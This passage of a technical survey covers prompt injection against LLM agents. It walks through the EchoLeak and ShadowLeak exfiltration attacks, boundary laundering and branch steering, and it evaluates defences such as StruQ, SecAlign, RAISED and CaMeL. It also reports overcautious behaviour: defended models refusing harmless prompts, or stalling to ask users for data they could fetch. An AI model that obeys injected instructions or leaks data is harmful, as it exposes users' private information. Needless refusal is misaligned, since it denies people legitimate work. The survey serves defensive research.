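The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that attacks never succeed in 37% of scenarios and that each attempt on the rest has a 7.5% chance of success. The average success rate for one attempt is still 4.7%, but the chance of at least one success is 34% after ten attempts and 63% after 100, almost exactly as measured. Other mixtures would fit too, so this doesn't show that 37% of the scenarios are safe. But it explains why further attempts bring fewer new successes once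 attacks have succeeded in the easy scenarios.

Attack attempts may also not be independent, which can help an attacker who learns from each failure. An attack that works on one person's agent will probably work on others that use the same model and harness, so the attacker can develop it on their own copy and then send it to thousands of people. But repeating the same text gains little if the model always gives the same answer.

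### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. Researchers at the security company Aim found that an outsider could extract private data by sending an employee one email (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*).

The attack worked without the employee opening the email or clicking anything. When the employee asked Copilot a question related to the email, Copilot retrieved it and put it in the model's context along with internal material. The model followed the email's instructions, picked out sensitive information and included it in the web address of an image in its reply. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker.

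The researchers got past all of Microsoft's protections against this, including a classifier for injected prompts, a filter for outside links and limits on where images could load from. The email read like instructions to its human recipient, and Ravia argues that this makes such messages inherently hard for a classifier to detect. He also says that any data in Copilot's context could have leaked, including the chat history and retrieved files.

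The model didn't need a tool for sending messages, because displaying its reply was enough. A benchmark that counts only harmful tool calls would have recorded no attack.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The public vulnerability record, CVE-2025-32711, was published in June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and an official assessment in the copy of the record published by GCVE (2025) lists exploitation as "none". Aim sells protection against this kind of attack, but Microsoft's own record confirms the flaw. Ravia doesn't report how often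 Copilot retrieved the email or followed its instructions, so the demonstration gives no success rate.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, which affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with hidden instructions could make the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and visit a web address that contained what it had found. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims. But the request to that address came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not have recorded a successful attack.

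## Can trusted and untrusted text be kept apart within one context?

Trusted and untrusted text can be kept only partly apart within one context. A harness can mark text from outside, and developers can train a model to give instructions in that text less weight. In some tests these methods cut the success rate of standard attacks to about 1%. Neither method guarantees separation. An agent that ignores every instruction in a tool result also can't finish some of the tasks its user sets.

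### Marking text from outside

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tests three ways for a harness to mark outside text before the model reads it. In each, the system prompt explains the mark and tells the model not to obey instructions in the marked text.

- *Delimiting* puts a symbol at the start and end of the text.
- *Datamarking* replaces every space with a symbol, so the mark runs through the whole text.
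- *Encoding* rewrites the text in a code such as base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

The experiment used 1,000 generated documents, each containing a request to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised these documents without protection, it followed 50–60% of the requests, and a warning in the system prompt barely helped. Delimiters halved that rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 still performed well.

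An attacker who knows the delimiter can type it into an email and appear to end the marked text early, so Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting. They suggest choosing a new random marker for every call. If the marker has $k$ characters from a set of $N$, an attacker guesses it with probability $1/N^k$, which is about 1 in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30. This makes the marker hard to forge, but the model can still follow an instruction in correctly marked text.

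*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests in which a harness inserted a marker every eight characters. The results suggest that the marker helps mainly by breaking the attacker's phrases into unusual tokens, which may make the instruction harder for the model to recognise. It isn't clear that the marker works by showing the model who wrote the text. The paper warns that the method would probably work less well in some languages.

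Results on newer models vary widely. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, tried delimiting with three open models on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. Delimiting cut the attack success rate on Qwen3.8-27B from 5.8% to 0.9%, but on Gemma-4-12B the rate rose from 39.5% to 43.9%. They didn't test the two stronger kinds of marking.

Hines and colleagues compare the problem to old telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as people's voices. Callers could make free long-distance calls by playing the right tones into the handset. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues would like a similar separation in language models but see no straightforward way to build it with current designs.

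### Training on separate channels

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) approximates a separate channel with reserved tokens and training. The developer's program submits the instruction and the data separately. A front end joins them with reserved tokens and deletes any text in the data that would turn into one of those tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one such string can join the two halves of another.

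Reserved tokens alone don't make a model respect the boundary, so Chen and colleagues also train it to do so. Half of their training examples are ordinary. In most of the others, the data contains an extra instruction, sometimes after a fake answer that makes the real task look finished. The target response never follows the extra instruction.

They tested two models with 7 billion parameters by trying to make them print a particular word.

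| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake answer with the real markers | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Text that another model refines over many attempts | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Text optimised with access to the model's weights | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

StruQ stopped nearly all handwritten attacks, and the quality of the models' ordinary answers hardly changed. It did much worse against attacks optimised by a program. In the second row of the table, 68% of the injections were closely related in meaning to the user's task. StruQ's training used random instructions from other tasks, so it included few injections that looked relevant.

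Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trace part of this weakness to the training objective. StruQ makes the right response more likely without showing the model which response to avoid. SecAlign uses pairs. For an input $x$ that contains an injection, $y_w$ is a response to the user's instruction and $y_l$ is a response to the attacker's. Let $r_\theta$ be the probability of $y_w$ divided by that of $y_l$ in the model being trained, and let $r_0$ be the same ratio in the original model. Training then minimises

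$$\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{r_0}{r_\theta}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls as the first response gains probability relative to the second.

On five models, this cut the success rate of handwritten attacks to 0% and of most optimised attacks to below 10%, at least four times lower than with StruQ. The attackers had full access to the model's weights, which real attackers often lack. But each test used one instruction and one piece of data, so the results don't show what happens when an agent reads a dozen tool results and acts on its own earlier thoughts.

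### Training on an order of authority

Most agents need more than two channels, because a user should be able to overrule a web page but not the developer, and a developer wants the model to follow the user on most things. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) therefore trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranking ones.

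If a lower-level instruction fits with the higher-level ones, the model should follow it. To teach this, the OpenAI researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to produce the response to the whole request. If a lower-level instruction conflicts with a higher-level one or is unrelated to it, the model should act as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. In that case, the training target was the response the model would have given without that instruction, or a refusal if it couldn't proceed.

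This training improved resistance by up to 63% on the kinds of attack it included. It also improved resistance to some kinds it left out, including injections in the results of tools other than a browser. It worked much better than a system prompt that listed the order of authority. But the model became more likely to refuse harmless prompts in two sets that the researchers had designed to test for excessive caution.

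However, Wallace and colleagues used a simpler rule for tool results. They trained the model to ignore every instruction it encountered while browsing. They said they wanted to refine this rule later and that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini with the method, but the model still failed to prioritize the system's rule in most of the formatting conflicts that Geng and colleagues tested. The training evidently didn't teach the model to rank instructions by role in general.

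Later researchers have changed both the levels and the training. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make a model reason about which instruction takes priority. A second model rewrites half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt, and the model in training earns a reward for handling the conflict correctly. The experiments cover only system and user messages.

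*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines five levels: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message and, at the bottom, data and tool outputs. The model has to learn which level takes priority in each of the ten possible pairs. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a training dataset meant to improve this skill in frontier models. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that still give a lower-priority request too much weight internally and let it override the system's rule.

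Better training also makes mistakes in the harness more serious. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that once the harness tags text as privileged, the model gives that text more influence, as it was trained to do. OpenClaw's harness made such a mistake when it tagged strangers' group-chat messages as the user's.

### A mark on every token

A role tag comes at the start of a message, and the model has to carry that information forward to each token. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead encodes the information in the tokens themselves by giving each one two embeddings, one for when it appears in an instruction and one for when it appears in data.

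The data version is a rotation of the ordinary one. ASIDE groups the numbers in the embedding into pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

$$(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, \ldots) \rightarrow (-x_2, x_1, -x_4, x_3, \ldots)$$

The two versions have the same length and are at right angles, since each pair contributes $-x_1x_2 + x_2x_1 = 0$ to their dot product. In the invoice task, the model would receive "forward" as one list of numbers in the clerk's request and a different list in the supplier's email. The supplier can't choose the version, because the harness chooses it based on the text's source. Pant and colleagues' argument that models can't guarantee separation doesn't cover this design.

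The rotation adds no parameters, but the model needs some training to adapt to it. Zverev and colleagues trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. They compared these with models that had the usual embeddings and relied on special tokens and a prompt to mark the data. Averaged over the six models, the rotation reduced the attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections in text and from 45.6% to 28.1% on a set modelled on StruQ's. The quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same.

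Another test shows that the rotation itself contributes to this. When the researchers gave the injected words the instruction version of their embeddings and changed nothing else, the model obeyed them almost twice as often. Still, 28.1% is a high failure rate. The rotation marks which words are data, but the model has to learn in training how to treat them.

Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges. In a ReAct loop, the harness would also have to pick a version for the model's own thoughts. If thoughts get the instruction version, a request that the model copies from an email into a thought is no longer marked as data. If they get the data version, the model might give too little weight to its own plan.

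### Checking what caused an action

Another approach leaves the model as it is and tests an action before the harness carries it out. *CausalArmor*, a 2026 paper, does this by asking how much the action depends on each part of the context. Let $c$ be the whole context, $s$ one part of it and $a$ the proposed tool call. The influence of $s$ is roughly

$$\log P(a \mid c) - \log P(a \mid c \text{ without } s)$$

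Suppose the invoice agent proposes to email the clerk's documents to an outside address, an action with probability 0.6. Removing the clerk's request lowers the probability to 0.5, while removing the supplier's email lowers it to 0.001. The request's influence is about 0.2 and the email's is about 6.4, which suggests that the email prompted the action. *CausalArmor* makes this comparison only before sensitive actions, and cleans the outside text if it has more influence than the user's request.

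The agent's thoughts complicate the test. If the agent has already written that it will send the documents "as requested", the action may remain likely after the harness removes the email. *CausalArmor* therefore also masks earlier reasoning when it finds an attack. *AgentSentry* describes how injections can take effect several steps later. It reruns the agent from the point where a tool returned its result, with parts of the context changed. If the tool result is determining the agent's actions instead of the user's request, *AgentSentry* cleans the result and lets the agent continue.

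Both methods can catch an attack without recognising its wording, but they require extra calls to the model. But untrusted text can influence an agent's next action without being an attack. For example, a user might ask an agent to change a password without mentioning the verification code that the service sends by email. If the email tells the agent to enter the code, it directly causes the next action, and the user wants the agent to take that action.

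### Instructions that the user wants followed

Dhouib and colleagues found that earlier training methods cause failures of this kind. In one password task, the undefended model reads the code from the inbox and changes the password. A defended model stops and asks the user for the code, although it can open the inbox and was told to finish without help. In another task, a service won't open a course for enrolment until the syllabus is published. The defended models don't publish it and ask the user what to do.

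The researchers think the training repeatedly discourages the model from acting on commands in tool results and gives it few examples where acting on them is right. The model may then learn the shortcut of treating tool results as information but never as guidance.

The researchers give 11 examples from two models, none involving an attack. The undefended models finished all 11 tasks, models trained with SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign, finished five, and models that had only learned to copy target responses finished none. The researchers picked or designed these tasks to illustrate the problem, so the figures don't measure how often it occurs in practice.

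Marking the source of a text doesn't solve this problem, because the email with the code and an email with an injection would carry the same mark.

### RAISED

Dhouib and colleagues propose RAISED, a two-stage method that trains a model to behave under attack as it would have without the attack.

In the first, a frozen copy of the model generates small tool-use tasks, each with a few working tools and a program that checks for success. Many of the tasks depend on guidance in a tool result, such as a required next step or a corrected file name. Some of this guidance is written to resemble an injection, so the model can't learn to reject text by its tone. The frozen copy then solves the tasks, and the researchers keep 10,000 solutions that pass the checks. In separate calls, the same model writes injections for the tool results without seeing the user's request.

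In the second stage, a trainable copy reads these solutions, half of them with injections added. At each token $i$ that the model wrote, it learns to match the frozen copy's predictions for the clean version:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\sum_{i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $q_i$ gives the frozen copy's probabilities for the next token in the clean text, and $p_\theta$ gives the trainable copy's probabilities after reading $h'_i$, which may contain an injection. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. In the invoice task, the trainable copy would read the email including the hostile paragraph, but its target would be what the frozen copy wrote without that paragraph, which was to fetch the order and compare the quantities. The rest of the email stays in both versions, so training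 does not reward the model for ignoring it.

The table gives results on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark where outside text can contain helpful instructions as well as injections. "Solved" is the share of user tasks completed when there is no attack.

| Model | Defence | AgentDojo, solved | AgentDojo, attacks | AgentDyn, solved | AgentDyn, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | None | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
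| | SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| | RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | None | 48.5% | 11.7% | 25.0% | 17.6% |
| | SecAlign++ | 50.2% | 4.0% | 22.2% | 7.8% |
| | RAISED | 50.2% | 0.5% | 25.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | None | 88.7% | 5.8% | 66.7% | 4.2% |
| | Delimiting | 89.7% | 0.9% | 73.3% | 0.5% |
| | SecAlign++ | 88.7% | 1.9% | 70.0% | 1.5% |
| | RAISED | 87.3% | 0.9% | 68.3% | 0.1% |

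On Gemma, RAISED and SecAlign++ stop about the same share of attacks, but SecAlign++ lowers usefulness on AgentDyn by 16 points, while RAISED lowers it by less than 2. RAISED also raises the share of user tasks that Gemma finishes during attacks on AgentDojo from 64.0% to 80.5%. This share matters because a defense can block an attack by removing data the task needs, such as deleting a supplier's whole email along with the invoice in it. A separate filter that deleted any tool result that looked like an injection cut successful attacks on Gemma to 16.1%, but the agent then finished only 42.9% of the attacked tasks.

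RAISED's advantage is less clear elsewhere. On Qwen, plain delimiting does about as well without any training. With Gemma, SecAlign++ beat RAISED on three of five other tests of ordinary tool use, so it doesn't make a model less useful at every task. Dhouib and colleagues also trained SecAlign++ for far less time than its developers did, on data without tool calls. They report that longer training cut the attack success rate on Nemotron in AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7%, but also lowered Nemotron's score on a set of short programming problems from 64.6% to 13.4%.

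Much of the benefit seems to come from the practice tasks. When the researchers applied SecAlign++'s training objective to RAISED's data, Gemma solved 55.6% of the AgentDyn tasks, ten points more than with the original SecAlign++ data. RAISED's objective added another 4.4 points, only slightly more than the variation between training runs. Removing the instructions to generate tasks that depend on guidance from tools, along with other set patterns, lowered RAISED's score from 60.0% to 56.7%. A developer who wants a model to follow legitimate guidance apparently has to include plenty of it in training.

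RAISED trains a model to copy the original model's behaviour on clean text, including its mistakes. If the original model accepts a supplier's false claim about a phone call, this training doesn't teach the new model to check it. The injections may also be too easy to tell apart from real guidance, because the model wrote them without knowing the user's request. An attacker who can guess that the agent is checking an invoice could present a theft as part of the check. The optimised attacks on StruQ often worked by fitting the user's task like this.

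### What a lower rate is worth

All the attacks in the RAISED results were fixed in advance. Dhouib and colleagues also tried a program that learns from its failures, but in most settings it never had a first success to learn from, so they rightly don't count this as evidence of resistance. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested a range of published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers got past most of them, including defences with very low reported attack success rates.

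So a score of 1% against fixed attacks is little help in predicting how a defence would fare against a determined attacker. It is more useful for predicting how the defence would handle hostile text posted on a web page for any agent to read. Hines and colleagues also point out that an agent can accidentally obey instructions meant for human readers. Nobody adapts those instructions to a particular defence, and an agent may meet them far more often than a targeted attack.

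A lower success rate helps even against an attacker who keeps trying, because the user or the company running the agent has more time in which they might notice something and step in. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need two for a better than even chance of succeeding when the success rate is 39.5%, and 69 when it is 1%. The extra time helps much less if the attacker can practise in private first, as anyone can with open models like these.

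The value of a lower rate also depends on what the agent can do. For an agent that summarises news articles, cutting bad summaries from 40 to one per 100 attacks may protect users well enough. For an agent that can pay suppliers, one successful attack could cost more than the agent saves in a year. Dhouib and colleagues therefore recommend using their method in addition to access controls and limits on the agent's tools, and Wallace and colleagues suggest asking the user to approve certain actions.

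## What if untrusted text is kept away from the model that chooses the actions?

If the model that chooses an agent's actions never reads untrusted text, instructions in an email can't make it add a new action. Ordinary code can enforce this separation, so it doesn't depend on what the model learned in training. But an attacker can still supply false information, and the agent is less able to adjust its plan when a tool returns something unexpected.

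### The invoice task in CaMeL

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a Google DeepMind system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to have one model plan and act while another reads the untrusted text.

In CaMeL, a planning model turns the user's request into a program. For the clerk's invoice, a simplified version might be:

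```
found   = search_mailbox("paper supplier invoice")
msg_id  = extract(found, "ID of the message with the invoice")
email   = open_message(msg_id)
bill    = extract(email, "order number; number of boxes")
order   = fetch_order(bill.order_number)
ordered = extract(order, "number of boxes")
show_clerk(bill.boxes, ordered)
```

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how the parts work together:

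1. The planner writes the whole program from the clerk's request and the tool descriptions. It never sees an email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the tools and stores each result in a variable that the planner can name but can't read.
3. Each `extract` line sends stored text to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and returns its answer in a set form, such as an order number and a count.
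4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before a tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy. This is a Python function that checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

Suppose the supplier's email includes a request for the clerk's other invoices. Only the quarantined model reads it. Even if that model treats the request as an instruction, it can only fill in an order number and a count, and the program has no line that sends email.

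The attacker can still lie, though. The paragraph might get the quarantined model to output 50 boxes instead of 60, and the clerk would then see two matching numbers. The label would correctly show that the first number came from the email, but the interpreter can't detect that the number is wrong.

The policies matter when the program uses outside data in an action. Suppose the clerk also wants the comparison emailed to the contact named in the invoice. Sending an email is now part of the task, but the attacker controls the address. A policy can require that every recipient has permission to read everything in the message. The purchase order is internal, so the interpreter would block the email. It would also block it if the contact were genuine and the clerk wanted them to have the figures.

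The labels can be wrong. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) discuss a flaw that Garby and colleagues found in the interpreter. Suppose a program sets a variable to "not urgent" and changes it only if the email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, the variable keeps its first value, so that value depends on the email's content. But the interpreter may still label it as trusted because the line that would have changed it never ran.

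### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

*LACUNA* (2026) reproduces the CaMeL paper's results for AgentDojo's four environments. One of 949 attacks succeeded with OpenAI's o4-mini at high reasoning effort, and none did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weighted by the number of attacks in each environment, o4-mini's success rate on the users' tasks was about 76% and Gemini's was about 45%. In the travel environment, Gemini solved 1.4% of the tasks.

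Peters-Gill and colleagues compared CaMeL with undefended agents. They divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialised agents, with another agent to coordinate them, and ran CaMeL without security policies. "Solved" is the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Model | Solved, undefended | Solved, CaMeL | Attacks, undefended | Attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
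| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Newer models seem to cope better with having to write the whole program in advance. GPT-4.1 lost half of its successes, while GPT-5.5 lost about a sixth. Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps having associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its score fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and this study, so the study isn't an independent test.

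CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points and prevented no attacks, because none succeeded without it. It can still be useful, because the benchmark used only fixed attacks. When Edelman and colleagues used stronger imitations of a user, the slightly older GPT-5.4 carried out almost half of the injected tasks. CaMeL's protection against new actions doesn't depend on the attacker's wording, so it should also hold for attacks that the benchmark leaves out.

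An outside test was less favourable. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the original 629 attacks and 97 user tasks. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL solved only 29 of the tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw.

CaMeL also uses more tokens. On GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Developers also have to document the exact form of every tool's output, because the planner writes code to process results it won't see.

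### Fixing the plan first

Simpler designs give up some of this protection. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) compare several in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. These designs share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside text, and the harness allows only those calls. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss at a fixed address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email, because the model writes that after reading the calendar.

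A looser version fixes only the set of tools the agent can use. An agent that needs just the mailbox search and the purchasing system would lose the ability to send email for the rest of the task. This would stop the theft of the clerk's invoices, but it would offer little protection when the task involves sending email.

### Isolated workers

Another option is to give each piece of untrusted text to a short-lived model that has no tools and may return only a restricted answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file included in the email, but that file can't affect how the agent handles any other file. The attacker gains little, since a real invoice would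 have been included too.

If the worker that reads the untrusted text can only answer yes or no, its answer can't carry an instruction to the main model. A worker that returns a free-text summary could paraphrase the attacker's request and pass it on. If the task needs free text, the harness can store it in a variable that the main model can use without reading its contents, as in CaMeL.

Splitting a task among several full agents can undo the isolation. In one experiment, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each running CaMeL separately, to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. One agent retrieved the applicants' details from a database containing an injection. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its instructions to the third agent, which sent the messages. The third agent's planner treated the coordinator as its user, so it took the attacker's request as part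 of a trusted instruction and also emailed the data to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. It accounts for every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their table. They argue that any hierarchy of agents with an untrusted tool will be vulnerable to it under some user request, if the agents can include tool results in their instructions to each other.

Splitting each message between agents into two parts prevents this. One part contains the instructions, and the interpreter rejects that part if any of it depends on a tool result. The other contains the data, which the receiving planner can't read. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded on any of the five models. The share of tasks solved fell further, to 66.0% for GPT-5.5 and 24.7% for GPT-4.1.

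### Permission limits

A harness can also let the model read everything but restrict what it may do. In Progent, for example, a model writes a policy from the user's request. The harness checks every tool call against the policy, and the policy can change after each successful call, as *CapLite* (2026) describes. In SecureClaw's comparison, Progent solved 59 of 97 tasks, twice as many as CaMeL, but at least 20 of the 629 attacks succeeded.

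Progent's policy updates are a weak point. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that Progent feeds unrestricted tool results to the model that revises the policy. An attacker who knows this can write text that causes that model to loosen the policy.

Bhattarai and Vu would leave the decision to ordinary code. The model proposes an action from a fixed list, and a function $\sigma$ gives a verdict:

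$$\sigma(\text{action}, \text{parameters}, \text{context}) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\}$$

The context includes the user's identity and labels on the data. No wording can change the output of $\sigma$, so if the code is correct and every action goes through it, the agent can't carry out a forbidden action. But Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that an allowed action can still do harm. For example, an agent with permission to send email can send a harmful one.

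Rules that allow the right actions are also hard to write. Xiang and colleagues discuss one of CaMeL's policies for AgentDojo's banking tool, which roughly requires that the recipient of a payment come from the user alone. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the account details come from the email, so the policy blocks a payment the user wants. If a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers, the recipient comes from the user, but the agent looks up the price online, where a hostile page can give an inflated one. The policy still allows the payment because it doesn't restrict where the amount comes from.

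### When a result has to change the plan

The ReAct loop is useful because an observation can change the next action, and all these restrictions limit that. How much this matters depends on the task.

One AgentDojo task asks the agent to pay the bill in a file called bill-december-2023.txt. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example of a task that an agent can plan in full from the request: read the file, then send the money. The agent doesn't know the amount or account number at the start, but it can fill them in later without changing the plan.

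Fixing a failing program is different. Xiang and colleagues consider a request to run a set of tests and repair whatever fails. The failure might come from an off-by-one boundary check or from two processes that interfere with each other. The agent needs to read different files in each case, and every repair can change what fails next. A predetermined program could repeat the cycle of testing and repair and let a quarantined model write the repairs, but then untrusted text could influence code that the agent later runs.

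A plan can include branches for likely problems, such as a search that returns nothing. But nobody can list every error in advance, and an attacker who controls the result a branch depends on may be able to choose which branch runs.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. In some runs on another benchmark, an agent couldn't get data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The coordinating agent's program continued as if the dates were correct, though a model that read the reply could have detected the change.

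According to Li and colleagues, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan, so the benchmark probably understates this drawback. But those six tasks can't account for most of the losses in the table. GPT-4.1, for example, lost 40 percentage points, and six tasks are worth only about 6 points. Most of the tasks it lost must have been possible to plan in advance, but GPT-4.1 failed to write a program that solved them. Better models can reduce these failures.

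AgentDyn, Li and colleagues' benchmark with helpful instructions in outside text, has 60 tasks that all require the agent to revise its plan. They take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. CaMeL and two other defences that rely on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness on AgentDyn. Progent also did much worse than on AgentDojo, because it is difficult to write accurate permissions for a larger set of tools. Li and colleagues ran their main comparison on GPT-4o, an old model, so the defences might lose less usefulness with newer planners.

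### Recovering some flexibility

Researchers have tried several ways to keep the isolation and lose less of the adaptability.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work through a graphical interface, where the next click normally depends on what is on the screen. The planner writes a program with branches for many possible situations. At each branch, a quarantined model checks the screen to answer a question, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the interpreter picks the matching branch. The average plan had about 40 branches and 41 tool calls, compared with 4 branches and 5 tool calls for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

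This retained up to 57% of frontier models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because the system prompt supplied routines for common problems. The attacker can't add a branch, but can influence which one the agent takes. For example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice could get the agent to click it and open a hostile site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tested checks that compare the screenshot with the page's code or consult a second model, and found ways to attack both.

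Fides, a 2025 system, has the planner choose one action per turn but hides the tool results from it. PFI, a similar defence, replaces results with placeholders. Xiang and colleagues note that a model may struggle to act on a result it can't read, and that some tasks need the hidden information.

**Repairing a plan before it runs.** Nikolaou and colleagues convert CaMeL's program into a map of every path it could take, then check the map against a set of rules. One of their rules is

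$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path", and a tainted value is one that untrusted text could have influenced. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of it and writes a new program. All this happens before the agent calls a tool, so a bad plan doesn't fail with some of its actions already done. But it doesn't let the agent respond to what the tools return. The rule above would stop the inflated payment to Joe, but it would also stop the agent from paying any bill whose amount it had read in an untrusted invoice.

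*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which keeps a single ReAct loop and uses a programming language's type system to track what the agent's code may do with each piece of data. TACIT solved a similar share of AgentDojo tasks to CaMeL. The benchmark counted one attack as successful because the agent quoted the user a planted review recommending a different hotel, although it booked the right one. SecureClaw also keeps the loop, and few attacks on it succeed, but that low rate isn't guaranteed.

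Xiang and colleagues propose letting an agent change its plan in response to tool results if a second model approves each change. The second model would receive a structured description of the change instead of the raw email or web page. Suppose an agent needs last week's sales and finds that the company has replaced the service that supplied them. The agent proposes using the new service, and the second model checks whether this fits the user's request. An attacker has less room to influence that check, but the new service's address may still come from untrusted text. Xiang and colleagues accept that their proposal gives no complete guarantee, and they did not test it.

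### What deployed agents do

The standard tool loops that OpenAI and Anthropic document, including the one in Codex, still pass tool results to the model that chooses the next action. The companies rely on training and on safeguards around the model rather than keeping untrusted text away from it.

GPT-5.6 can call its tools by writing programs that look a little like CaMeL's. But it may write such a program after reading untrusted text, and it reads whatever the program returns.

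Li and colleagues conclude that nearly all the defences they tested are far from ready for real use. That judgement fits general-purpose agents better than narrow ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues chose designs for each of ten applications. For an email and calendar assistant, they considered a fixed plan, a quarantined model and a complete program written in advance. For a software engineering agent, they applied only one of their six designs, the quarantined model.
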